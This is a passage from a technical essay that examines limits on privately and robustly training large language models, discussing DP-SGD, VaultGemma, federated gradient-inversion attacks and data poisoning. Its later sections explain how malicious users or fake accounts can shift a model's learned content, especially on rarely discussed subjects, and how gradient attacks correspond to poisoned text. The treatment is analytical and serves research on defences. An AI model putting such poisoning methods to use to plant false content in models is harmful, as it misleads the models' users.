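A simple method comes within a constant factor of this limit. It computes the true average and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ(ε,δ)·Δ/N to every coordinate. The result is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and its expected squared error is σ²dΔ²/N².

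This expression has no logarithm of d, and the lower bound doesn't need one either. The factor (log 2d)⁴ comes from a more general theorem of Kattis and Nikolov, which covers vectors restricted to any symmetric convex set. When the vectors can point in any direction up to length Δ, a corollary in the same paper gives a bound with no logarithm of d. Bassily and colleagues had earlier proved another such bound, which says that the distance from the true average is at least of the order of Δ·√d/(εN), or of Δ if that is smaller. The 2022 theorem is therefore weaker than it could have been, by a very large factor.

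### A worked example

El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow like √d. Leaving out σ and the logarithm, they get a bound of d²/N². They conclude that accuracy requires d to be much smaller than N, which is impossible with trillions of parameters. They don't give an example with a specific number of users, so the numbers and conclusions in the example below are not theirs.

Take d = 10¹² parameters, N = 10⁹ users and Δ = √d = 10⁶, as if each entry of a user's vector were about 1. Then

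dΔ²/N² = (10¹² · 10¹²) / 10¹⁸ = 10⁶.

The factor (log 2d)⁴ is about 6 × 10⁵, which cancels nearly all of this. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², the published formula gives a squared error of about 12, ignoring the unknown constant. The noise-adding method has a squared error of about 6 × 10⁷. The sharper bounds show that no method can guarantee much less, so the true limit is millions of times higher than the formula's value.

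Whether a total squared error of 6 × 10⁷ is large depends on the comparison. Spread over a trillion coordinates, it amounts to noise of only about 0.008 in each, against entries of about 1. The total also depends on the units. Measuring the same vectors in units a thousand times smaller would make the squared error a million times larger without making the average less useful. The requirement that d be much smaller than N comes from asking for a total squared error below 1, which for a trillion coordinates means computing each to within about one part in a million.

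If we measure against Δ² instead, the bound is d/N², which is 10⁻⁶ in the example, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵ with σ² included. By this standard, N has to be much larger than σ√d, which is about 8 million users, so a billion is plenty.

But this comparison is too generous when users disagree, because their vectors may be long but point in different directions and mostly cancel, leaving an average much shorter than Δ. In least squares, a developer who learns nothing and answers zero has a loss per user ½‖x̄‖² above the minimum. A developer who uses a private average has a loss above the minimum by half the squared error of that average. The squared error divided by ‖x̄‖² is therefore the share of the possible improvement lost to privacy. With the same d, N, ε and δ as before, this share depends on the length of the true average as follows.

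| Length of the true average | Share of the improvement lost to noise |
|---|---|
| Δ | 0.006% |
| Δ/10 | 0.6% |
| Δ/100 | 63% |
| Δ/1,000 | over 100% (answering zero is better) |

With ε = 0.1, the loss is about 90 times larger, so users whose average is Δ/10 would lose more than half of the improvement. Bassily and colleagues prove their bound on worst-case datasets that are close to the bottom of the table. The true average of these datasets is about as short as the error, so a private method can do little better than answer zero.

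Accuracy therefore requires N to be much larger than σ√d times the ratio of Δ to the length of the average, which doesn't imply that d must be much smaller than N. Leaving σ aside, this requirement is as demanding as keeping d much smaller than N only if the average is a million times shorter than the longest contributions. It still becomes harder to meet as models grow. The theorem doesn't establish how well real users' gradients agree.

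The assumption that Δ grows like √d matters less than it seems. In DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), the standard private training method, the developer shortens any gradient above a chosen length and adds noise in proportion to that length, so the developer chooses Δ. But shortening the gradients also shortens their average, so a smaller Δ doesn't by itself improve the ratio in the table.

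### From one average to a whole training run

Training computes an average at each of many steps, and each noisy average uses up some of the privacy budget. For a fixed total budget, the noise in each step has to grow with the square root of the number of steps. With 10,000 steps, the noise in each is 100 times larger than it would be with one step.

For convex losses, which have no local minima other than the lowest one, this adds little further error. Bassily and colleagues proved that noisy gradient descent ends with a total loss about √d/ε above the minimum, up to logarithms, when both the steepness of the loss and the range of the parameters are 1, and they proved a matching lower bound. In the example with ε = 1, the excess per user is about 10⁶/10⁹, or 0.1% of the largest possible loss, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee needs about N² steps with one example each,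 or 10¹⁸ steps here, so it shows what is possible under privacy but does not give a practical method.

Neural networks have losses that are not convex, and noise affects them differently. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023) reports experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, in which noise did the most harm early in training. The reasoning in the table predicts the most harm late in training, when the users' gradients nearly cancel. Given a limited number of passes with little or no noise, it was best to use them all at the start. The suggested explanation is that early training selects a region of parameter space and later steps only refine the model within it. A model trained privately throughout ended up in a different region from one trained on public data, and distance from the true average is a poor guide to this kind of damage.

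### Gradients that vary in few directions

The most promising way to keep privacy noise from hurting accuracy in high dimension relies on the loss being flat in most directions. Suppose noise shifts each parameter by a small random amount of typical size τ near the end of training. The expected loss per user rises by about ½τ² times the sum of the curvatures of the loss in all d directions. In least squares every curvature is 1, so the sum is d. If the loss had curvature 1 in 1,000 directions and were flat in all the others, the sum would be 1,000. For a model with a trillion parameters, this would make the increase in loss a billion times smaller. The noise would still move the parameters just as far, but mostly in directions that don't affect predictions.

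Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, proved a result of this kind for convex losses. Let G_k be a limit on the length of the gradient outside some fixed set of k directions, so that G₀ limits the whole gradient. If G_k falls at least as fast as G₀/k^c for some c above ½, then DP-SGD has an excess loss of at most the order of

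G₀D · ( √(log(1/δ)) / (εN) )^(2c/(1+2c)),

where D is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters, and N counts the protected records. The dimension d has disappeared. With c = 1 and the numbers of the worked example, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ of G₀D, compared with 5 × 10⁻³ under the ordinary bound. It doesn't contradict the theorems on averaging, because their worst cases are problems in which all directions matter equally.

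To see whether language models are like this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They trained about 7 million parameters on over 60,000 examples with ε = 8. Private training reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without privacy. They then collected the gradients from 2,000 training steps and found the directions in which these varied most. They repeated the private training with every gradient restricted to the top 100 directions, while still adding noise to all 7 million parameters. Accuracy was as good as before, so 100 directions contained nearly everything the model needed to learn for this task.

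Li and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully confirm their condition, and the measured decay appears too slow to satisfy it. The singular values, which measure how much the gradients vary in each direction, fell roughly as k^−0.6. By that fit, about a fifth of the gradients' squared length lies outside the top 100 directions, whereas the condition allows less than 1%. Random variation between batches may account for part of this remainder. The experiment gives better evidence than the theorem does that the remainder doesn't matter, but it covers one easy task with a model already trained on English. Its privacy guarantee also covered single examples rather than users.

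*No Subspace to Track* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two larger language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B. In each parameter matrix, between a few and about 20 directions held half of the gradient's squared size, and the rest formed a long, nearly even tail. When each direction was counted by its size instead of its squared size, the top 128 held only 46–68% of the total, and no clear break separated them from the rest.

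This is a difficulty for methods that first identify the important directions and then ignore the rest. *Privately Learning Subspaces* (2021) gives private algorithms for finding the subspace spanned by such directions when the data lie in it, exactly or with a small error. If that subspace changes from one sample to the next, there is no stable answer to find. Plain DP-SGD avoids this problem because it doesn't need to identify the important directions. But if the tail contains rare facts that the model learns from a few people each, as Feldman's long-tail argument suggests, the noise may erase those facts. Nobody appears to have measured this in a large model during pretraining.

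The shape of the set of possible contributions can also reduce the number of users needed. The general theorem of Kattis and Nikolov replaces √d with the set's Gaussian width, roughly how far the set extends in a random direction. For all vectors of length up to 1, the width is about √d, or a million in the example. If the absolute values of each user's entries must add up to at most 1, the width is only about 7. Ignoring constants, a private average with an error of 0.01 then needs about half a million users instead of 800 million. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) has since provided lower bounds that take the set's shape into account. To get this reduction for language models, a developer would need to show that users' gradients lie in a set with such a shape, or force them into one without losing too much information.

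Private fine-tuning succeeds partly because the hardest learning has already happened in pretraining, without privacy protection. Whether private training from the start can work well is a separate empirical question, on which models such as Google's VaultGemma provide early evidence.

### Users who resemble one another

If all users' vectors are close together, removing one user hardly changes the average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learning from such homogeneous users is "intuitively differentially private", but they consider it unrealistic to assume that users are this similar in their language.

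When users' vectors are similar, a well-designed method can use less noise, but an ordinary average still isn't private, because the definition has to hold for every possible dataset, including one with a single unusual person in it. *Instance-optimal Mean Estimation Under Differential Privacy* (2021) studies methods whose error depends on w(D), the spread of the vectors in the dataset, instead of on the largest length anyone could have submitted. If Δ is 10⁶ but all users lie within 10³ of one another, the noise can be about a thousand times smaller. These methods must also find out privately where the users lie, and the same paper proves that, for a fixed level of privacy, even privately naming a point between the lowest and highest values in every coordinate takes at least on the order of √d users.

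More data from each person can also help. *Private Mean Estimation with Person-Level Differential Privacy* (2024) considers people who each supply m samples from the same bell-shaped distribution. Under the strictest form of differential privacy, with δ = 0, estimating the mean to within an error of α requires at least on the order of d/(αε√m) people. Increasing m from 1 to 10,000 reduces this minimum by a factor of 100, because each person's average is then much closer to everyone else's.

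This reply works only to the extent that users' averages differ because their samples are small. Suppose users' true averages have a standard deviation of about 0.1 in each coordinate, and each user's samples have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 samples per user, the standard deviation of the measured averages is about 0.14, and with 10,000 it is still about 0.10. The reply therefore helps most with grammar and common knowledge, where people write alike, and least with opinions and personal facts.

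### Federated learning

In federated learning, users or organisations keep their raw data and send only updates computed from it, usually gradients. A server averages the updates and returns an improved model to everyone. This technique is often described as privacy-preserving, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues call an extremely damaging misconception. They report that this misconception has been used to justify COVID-19 detection systems without differential privacy.

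Federated learning changes where the data are stored, but it doesn't limit what the average reveals. With two participants and a plain average, either one can double the average and subtract their own vector to recover the other's exactly. With more participants, a similar calculation gives each one the average of everybody else's vectors. Encrypting individual updates to hide them from the server doesn't solve the problem, since the participants still receive the finished model. If federated training is as accurate as ordinary training, that model can memorize the same details as one trained ordinarily.

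Updates can also reveal training data. Early attacks, mostly on images, reconstructed it from individual gradients. Text proved harder to recover, especially when an average combined many sentences. *SOMP* (2026) describes an attack by a curious server that recovers text from gradients averaged over several samples. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) showed that an ordinary participant could recover the others' text during the fine-tuning of a language model. The attacker followed the rules and used only the models that every participant receives. The attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other participants' sentences word for word, and every sentence it returned was correct. Its main idea is to subtract the effect of each recovered sentence from the average, which makes the remaining ones easier to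 find.

The test used plain averages without added noise, and practical systems may be harder to attack. *TIGER* (2026) warns against relying on this, since earlier attacks on noisy or compressed updates may have failed only because they were weak. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how good the attacks are. Developers can combine it with federated learning, but the bound on private averages then still applies.

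The error can be much larger if the participants don't trust the server. A trusted server can add noise once, to the average. Without one, each participant may have to add enough noise to protect their own update before sending it. The squared error is then about σ²dΔ²/N, N times larger than with a trusted server. In the worked example, this is about 60,000 times the squared error of answering zero. Cryptographic methods that reveal only the sum of the updates can remove most of the extra error, because each participant then needs to add only a small share of the total noise.

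## What privately trained language models achieve

How well private training works in practice depends on how real gradients behave, so the bounds on private averaging don't settle it. The best evidence comes from VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google released in September 2025. Google trained it with differential privacy from the first step and published enough detail for outsiders to check the arithmetic.

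### How DP-SGD works

Suppose a developer has N training examples and wants batches of about B. Each step of DP-SGD goes as follows:

1. Pick a batch at random, giving every example the same chance, B/N, of entering it.
2. Compute the gradient for each example in the batch separately. If a gradient is longer than a fixed length C, shorten it to C without changing its direction ("clipping").
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to each of the d coordinates. The number z is the noise multiplier.
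4. Divide the result by B and use it to update the parameters, as in ordinary training.

For a chosen δ, an accounting program then calculates the privacy budget ε of the whole run from z, B/N and the number of steps T. Developers usually fix ε and δ first, then look for the smallest z that meets them.

Clipping ensures that any one example can change the sum by at most C, and the noise can hide a change of that size. Choosing each batch at random adds protection, because an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given example. A drawback of clipping is that it shortens the longest gradients most, and these tend to come from examples that the model predicts badly, including unusual ones.

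The noise left in the average has a length of about zC√d/B, so a larger model or a smaller batch means more noise.

### Smaller models and larger batches

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out such laws for DP-SGD in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words, ranging from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. Testing every combination of ε, batch size and dataset size would have taken too much compute, so they varied the ratio of noise multiplier to batch size, z/B. This ratio is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient when the clipping norm C is 1.

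Every run used batches of 1,024 examples, with one of 18 levels of noise or none. The loss for a batch of a million was predicted from the runs whose noise was as low as a batch that large would allow. This assumes that the privacy noise far outweighs the natural variation between batches, which earlier work had found in most practical cases.

The best private model was much smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10²² arithmetic operations for training, the best size is about 10⁸ parameters with privacy and about 10¹⁰ without it. The computation saved by using a smaller model goes to processing more text, mostly in larger batches. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, but for ε between 1 and 10 a good ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection against someone trying to find out whether a person's data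 were included, the ratios were closer to those for ε = 1 than to those for training without noise.

More compute also eventually stops helping, which doesn't happen in ordinary training at these scales. With 10⁸ people who contribute one sequence each and ε = 1, the loss hardly improves beyond about 10²⁰ operations, spent on a model of 114 million parameters. This happens because the noise in the average levels off as batches grow. Doubling a small batch nearly halves the noise, but when the batch is already a large share of the dataset, random selection protects privacy less, so z has to grow almost in step with B. The resulting noise floor reflects the bound on private averages. For a given number of steps, the developer can lower it only by collecting data from more people or by accepting a larger ε.

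In an example from McKenna and colleagues, privately training a model with a billion parameters would take data from a billion people, a "generous" ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. They note that without privacy, scaling laws suggest a model of about 20 billion parameters and 2 billion examples.

### VaultGemma

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) refined these laws and used them to plan the training run. The final loss came within 1% of their prediction. They trained on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier Google model, Gemma 2 27B, cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens. The run took 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614, which gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence. Each of 2,048 chips processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per step.

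With C = 1 and d = 10⁹, the length of the noise in each step's average is

0.614 · √(10⁹) / 517,989 ≈ 0.04,

or about 4% of the clipping length. With a batch of 1,024 and the same z, it would be 19 times the clipping length. A smaller batch would permit a lower z, since each sequence would take part less often, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. A billion dimensions are manageable because the noise grows only with √d, which is about 32,000, and the batch is 16 times larger than that.

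The comparison with C is somewhat too favourable because gradients from different texts partly cancel. If their average is a hundredth of C, the noise is nearly four times as long as the average. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues don't report the average's length. Even noise longer than the average doesn't necessarily prevent learning, because it points in a new random direction at every step. If the gradient in some direction stays the same for 100,000 steps, its contributions add up to 100,000 times one step's, while the noise in that direction adds up to only about 316 times one step's noise.

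Training with these batches takes a lot of compute. The run processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the data. That takes about 3 × 10²³ operations, using the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The same compute could train an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters, using the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

Larger models would be even harder to train privately. A trillion-parameter model would need batches of about 16 million sequences to keep the noise at 4% of C. Training it for the same number of steps as VaultGemma would take about 30,000 times as much compute. It would also take over 400 trillion tokens of text to keep each sequence's chance of selection as low as VaultGemma's.

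The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in percent, with those of a Google model of the same size trained without privacy and those of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

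Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. This seems fair on average, though VaultGemma scores well below even GPT-2 on HellaSwag. Private training accounts for only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2.

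VaultGemma loses most on factual recall. ARC-E and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests, usually with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Counting only points above guessing, VaultGemma's score is 58% of Gemma 3's on ARC-E and 39% on HellaSwag. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall without answer choices, it is 28%.

The team tested VaultGemma for memorization by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% edits. They detected no memorization, while every ordinary Gemma model showed some. This is encouraging, but finding nothing in a million samples is compatible with a true rate of about 3 in a million. The 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so that rate would mean tens of thousands of memorized passages. Longer prompts might also reveal more, as they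 did when Cooper and colleagues extracted *Beloved* from Llama.

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest released language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. As recently as June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presented it as proof that differential privacy works at production scale. The training system did work at that scale, but few developers would put a general-purpose model with these scores into production.

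### What a guarantee per sequence covers

With an ε of 2, any one sequence can change the probability of a result by at most a factor of 7.4, plus δ. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain informally in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that VaultGemma essentially cannot supply a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many.

Sequences don't correspond to documents, however, let alone to people. A long document fills several sequences. Some documents also appeared in the training mixture up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate privacy unit under the guarantee. The basic rule for groups multiplies ε by the number of units, so a short document with seven copies has ε = 14, the Apple setting that El-Mhamdi and colleagues cited as bad practice. Under the same rule, δ rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

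This rule is too pessimistic for DP-SGD. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) derives the tightest guarantee that DP-SGD gives to a group of examples. In the settings tested, ε grew nearly in proportion to group size for a fixed δ, whereas it grew exponentially under the generic calculation. The generic calculation must hold for any private algorithm, but DP-SGD rarely puts several members of a small group in the same batch. With VaultGemma's settings, a rough calculation by the tighter method gives an ε of about 6 for seven copies, at the original δ.

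That is much better than 14, but it still allows a factor of about 400, and it applies only if each copy fits into one sequence. Seven copies of a 20,000-token document would fill about 140 sequences, too many for any accounting method to give a meaningful guarantee.

The value of δ is also less strict than it looks. It should be far below 1/N, but it is slightly above 1/N when N is 12.7 billion sequences. This matters little in practice, because the same run satisfies a much smaller δ at a somewhat larger ε. Still, a developer who wanted a convincing guarantee would report a smaller δ.

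### Guarantees per user

Sinha and McKenna accept that the user would be a better unit of privacy wherever developers know which data belong to whom. Developers don't know this for most web text, so a user-level privacy guarantee is realistic mainly for data such as emails, forum posts and messages typed on a phone.

The simplest way to get a user-level privacy guarantee is to limit how much each person contributes. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a developer can keep at most b examples per user and then train with a privacy budget of ε/b per example. For ε = 2 and b = 100, the budget is 0.02 per example, which requires a great deal of noise. Charles and colleagues' tighter accounting reduces the noise considerably.

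Charles and colleagues also studied a method that picks users instead of examples. Each step averages the gradients of several examples from each chosen user, clips that average and adds enough noise to hide any one user's contribution. The gradients from a user's texts partly cancel if the texts are varied, which makes the average shorter. The developer can then clip to a shorter length and add less noise.

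*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) tested two methods, picking examples and picking users, by fine-tuning a model of 350 million parameters on news articles and posts from the programming forum StackOverflow. Both methods improved on the model without fine-tuning, and picking users was usually better. The cap on each user's contributions mattered a great deal, because a high cap means more noise for everyone to protect the most prolific writers, while a low one throws text away. For picking examples, a cap at the median number of examples per user worked well.

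The starting model in these experiments was trained without privacy protection, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Charles and colleagues also shuffled the data, although their privacy calculation assumes they drew each batch independently. They acknowledge that this can weaken the guarantee and that nobody should report such figures for real sensitive data.

Some text belongs to several people, such as an email thread with five participants. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) defines user-level privacy for such text, though the definition does not protect people who are only written about. Achieving this privacy requires selecting a subset of the data in which no more than a set number of examples belong to any one person. A simple greedy selection was competitive with more elaborate ones in most of the paper's tests.

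Google already trains small models in production with a privacy guarantee for each device. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system for Gboard, the Android keyboard. Phones upload encrypted text, and secure hardware on the server decrypts it only for training programs that Google has published in advance.

Because all the data are available before training starts, the server can spread each phone's contributions evenly. Training needs less noise when each phone contributes fewer times and at wider intervals. An English model trained on 11.8 million uploads used each phone in at most three rounds, at least 1,822 rounds apart. At the same point in training, the older system, which depended on when phones were idle and charging, had let a phone contribute in up to eight rounds, some as little as 561 rounds apart.

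In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new model did about as well as the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. Its privacy budget was a third as large on the scale Daly and colleagues use. The standard conversion gives an ε of at most 4.7 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 8.3 for the existing model.

This is a success for private training on sensitive text. But the models have at most 10 million parameters, a hundredth as many as VaultGemma, and they only have to suggest and correct words. The privacy guarantee is also per device, so someone with a phone and a tablet counts as two people. Nobody appears to have trained a general-purpose model even as large as VaultGemma from scratch with a per-user guarantee.

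### Private training and false statements

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that privately trained models make more false statements, instead of leaving out facts they haven't learned or admitting ignorance. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the text. An automated method called FactScore then split the text into single claims, and another language model checked each claim against the real article. The score is the percentage of claims that pass. The table gives the averages.

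| Articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science topics created after 2020 | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random sample | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma did significantly worse than each ordinary Gemma model. It scored about the same as GPT-2 on the science articles, even though its training data probably included them and GPT-2 predates them.

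None of these comparisons isolates the effect of privacy. Gemma 2 2B shares VaultGemma's training data but has twice as many parameters, and Gemma 3 was trained with a different recipe. FactScore is also imperfect, since a true claim may count as unsupported if the article doesn't mention it.

Ramesh and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using fine-tuning, where they could vary ε and keep the rest the same. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including articles on AI and science that were not in its original training data. Privacy lowered the score modestly. On the AI topics, it fell from 37.7 without privacy to 33.8 at ε = 16 and 31.6 at ε = 8. On science, it fell from 56.1 to about 53.5 at both settings. Human annotators who checked texts on 30 AI topics also found fewer supported claims when the model was fine-tuned privately.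 Facts that GPT-J had already learned in pretraining were largely unaffected.

One explanation, proposed by Ramesh and colleagues, is that private training made the models less certain about the next word, so they spread probability over more candidates, including wrong ones when the topic was unfamiliar. When asked about AlphaEvolve, a Google AI system, the private models described a video game. The ordinary fine-tuned model correctly identified AlphaEvolve as an AI system but was wrong about its purpose.

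They also tested how often a fact must occur before a model learns it. They invented facts such as the capital of a fictional country and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times, and at ε = 13 or below, it learned none. A GPT-2 trained from random parameters did worse.

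These thresholds are weak evidence about training at VaultGemma's scale, because DP-SGD was very unlikely to work with so little data. The batches contained only 64 examples. If the model was the smallest GPT-2, with about 85 million parameters left to train, the noise at ε = 30 was over 70 times the clipping length, compared with 4% of that length for VaultGemma.

A rough calculation can estimate the threshold for VaultGemma. Each training sequence entered a batch about four times. Suppose that k sequences contain a fact and that each one pushes the parameters in the same direction by the full clipped length. Their total push is 4kC/B, while the noise in that direction adds up to about 0.614 · √100,000 · C/B, or 194C/B. The two are equal when k is about 50. But one fact contributes only a small part of the gradient of a 1,024-token sequence, so the number needed is probably much higher.

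VaultGemma's weakness on TriviaQA fits Feldman's long-tail argument, which predicts that a private learner loses accuracy mainly on things it has seen only a few times. It isn't proof, because weaker models tend to lack rare facts for other reasons too, and GPT-2 did even worse on that test. But the noise added for differential privacy would cause such a loss in any case, because it obscures rare public facts as well as secrets. A harmless detail that appears in one encyclopedia article gets as much protection as someone's home address, while a rumour repeated on thousands of pages gets almost none.

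## Poisoned training data and the limits of robust averaging

The other averaging theorem in El-Mhamdi and colleagues leaves privacy aside and concerns accuracy when some contributors are malicious. Of the N users, f are malicious, and the method has to estimate the honest users' average without knowing who is honest. Every vector, honest or malicious, has length at most Δ. According to the theorem, no method can guarantee a squared error of at most

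f²Δ² / (2(N − f)²).

### The proof

The proof needs only a few lines. Take any direction u, and suppose that N − f users send the vector −Δu while the remaining f send Δu. The method can't tell which of the following is true:

- The f users who sent Δu are malicious. All honest vectors are then −Δu, and so is their average.
- The malicious users are f of those who sent −Δu. The honest users are then the f who sent Δu and N − 2f who sent −Δu, and their average is −Δu + (2f/(N − f))·Δu.

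These two averages are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart. The method receives identical data in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which must be at least half that distance, fΔ/(N − f), from one of the averages. The square of fΔ/(N − f) is twice the figure in the theorem, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that they could have almost doubled their bound.

For example, suppose nine users send −1, one sends +1, and one of the ten is malicious. If the malicious user is the one who sent +1, the honest average is −1. If it is one of the other nine, the honest average is −7/9. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is −8/9, which is off by 1/9 either way. More computing power wouldn't help, because the data don't reveal which user is malicious.

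Ordinary averaging comes close to this minimum error. If every vector has length at most Δ, then f malicious users can move the average by at most 2fΔ/N, which is less than twice the unavoidable error. So a developer who enforces the length limit can't do much better than ordinary averaging in the worst case. More elaborate methods are worthwhile only when honest users' vectors vary less than the length limit allows.

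### One malicious user in a thousand

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a model of 10¹² parameters and one malicious user per thousand. They conclude that no method can bring the squared error below 10⁶, assuming, as in their privacy example, that Δ is about √d, or 10⁶. The theorem as stated gives a bound of 500,000, but its proof gives 10⁶.

A squared error of a million is one millionth of Δ², which is 10¹². In terms of distance, the estimate is off by 1,000 when contributions can be as long as 1,000,000, or by 0.1%. Spread evenly over a trillion coordinates, this is an error of 0.001 in each, against entries of about 1. But assuming an even spread is too optimistic, because attackers can choose the direction of the error, which is random for privacy noise, and concentrate all of it on a few parameters.

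The theorem also depends less on model size than the example suggests, because the number of parameters enters only through the assumption about Δ. The proof uses a single direction, so it applies equally to a model with one parameter. The error caused by privacy noise shrinks as more people contribute, but this limit stays the same however many users there are, as long as the malicious share doesn't change.

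The harm from an error of 0.1% of Δ depends on the length of the honest average. In the proof, that average is almost as long as Δ, so the harm is negligible. But a small change to the proof shrinks the honest average to the size of the error. Suppose f users send Δu, another f send −Δu and the rest send zero, and one of the two groups of f is malicious. The honest average is then either fΔ/(N − f) or −fΔ/(N − f) in the direction u, and no method can guarantee a smaller error than always answering zero.

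The table shows the loss that no method can rule out, as a share of the possible improvement. As in the least-squares privacy example, this share is the squared error divided by the squared length of the true average.

| Length of the honest average | 0.1% malicious | 1% malicious | 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| About Δ | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Δ/10 | 0.01% | 1% | all |
| Δ/100 | 1% | all | all |
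| Δ/1,000 | all | all | all |

El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider it extremely optimistic to assume that only one user in a thousand is malicious, since Facebook alone removed about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. The right-hand columns may therefore be more realistic for unfiltered social media. But as with privacy, the theorem doesn't determine which row describes a language model, because that depends on how far real users' gradients agree.

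### Why similar users are easier to protect

The error derived in the proof is possible only because an honest minority might hold views opposite to everyone else's. If the developer knew that all honest vectors lay close together, it could identify the f users who sent Δu as dishonest.

Suppose fewer than half of the users are malicious and any two honest vectors are at most a distance r apart. The developer can then discard every vector that has fewer than N − f vectors, counting itself, within r of it. This keeps every honest vector. It keeps a malicious vector only if that vector lies within r of some honest one, and hence within 2r of all of them. The attackers can therefore shift the average of the remaining vectors by at most 2fr/N. With r = 1,000 and one malicious user in a thousand, the shift is at most 2, compared with an unavoidable error of about 1,000 when honest vectors can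 lie anywhere within Δ = 10⁶.

Several groups have proved results of this kind for whole training runs. According to the 2022 version of the paper by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, one algorithm can make the gradient of the honest users' loss arbitrarily small, even for nonconvex losses. The algorithm requires that a majority of users be honest and that each user be able to supply as much data as necessary from the same distribution.

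El-Mhamdi and colleagues stress that writers differ from one another, but these differences alone give attackers only limited power. If 40% of people complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player with "Federer", fake accounts that make up 0.1% of all users can move that share by about 0.1 percentage points. They have far more influence on subjects that few people write about. If one honest user in 100,000 mentions a certain local official, the same fake accounts could outnumber the honest writers on that subject by a hundred to one. The model could then learn only the attackers' version, even though the average over all text would hardly change.

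### Malicious text and malicious gradients

In the theorem, attackers send vectors, as they can in federated learning, where participants send gradients themselves. Someone who poisons a language model usually publishes text, and the developer computes the gradients from it. This gives the attacker less freedom, because there may be no text that would produce the gradient they want.

For some simple models, this freedom makes no difference. El-Mhamdi and colleagues rely here on *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022), by Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and two co-authors, which studies linear and logistic regression. ("Byzantine", in computer science, describes participants who may behave in any way at all.) Every poisoned dataset corresponds to a gradient attack, because the attacker can compute the gradients of the poisoned data and send those. The paper proves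 the converse. For any gradient attack that settles down over time, some poisoned dataset leads to approximately the same shared model.

Linear regression shows why this is plausible. An example with input x and target z has the gradient (θ·x − z)x. An attacker who wants a particular gradient can choose x to point in the same direction and then choose z to give the gradient the right length. This works only for one value of θ, and θ changes during training, so the result still needs a proof. The proof applies to personalized learning, in which each user has their own model tied to a shared one. It assumes convex losses, among other conditions, and doesn't cover transformers.

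The averaging theorem does not rely heavily on this equivalence. Every vector in its proof comes from an honest user in one of the two cases, so the proof never needs a vector that only an attacker could send. The argument therefore also applies to text, with Δ replaced by half the greatest distance between the gradients of two people who might both be honest. The equivalence matters more for defences. A defence against arbitrary gradients also works against poisoned text, and Farhadkhani et al. show that, in their setting, a defence against text alone is no easier to build.

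### Attacks on one chosen input

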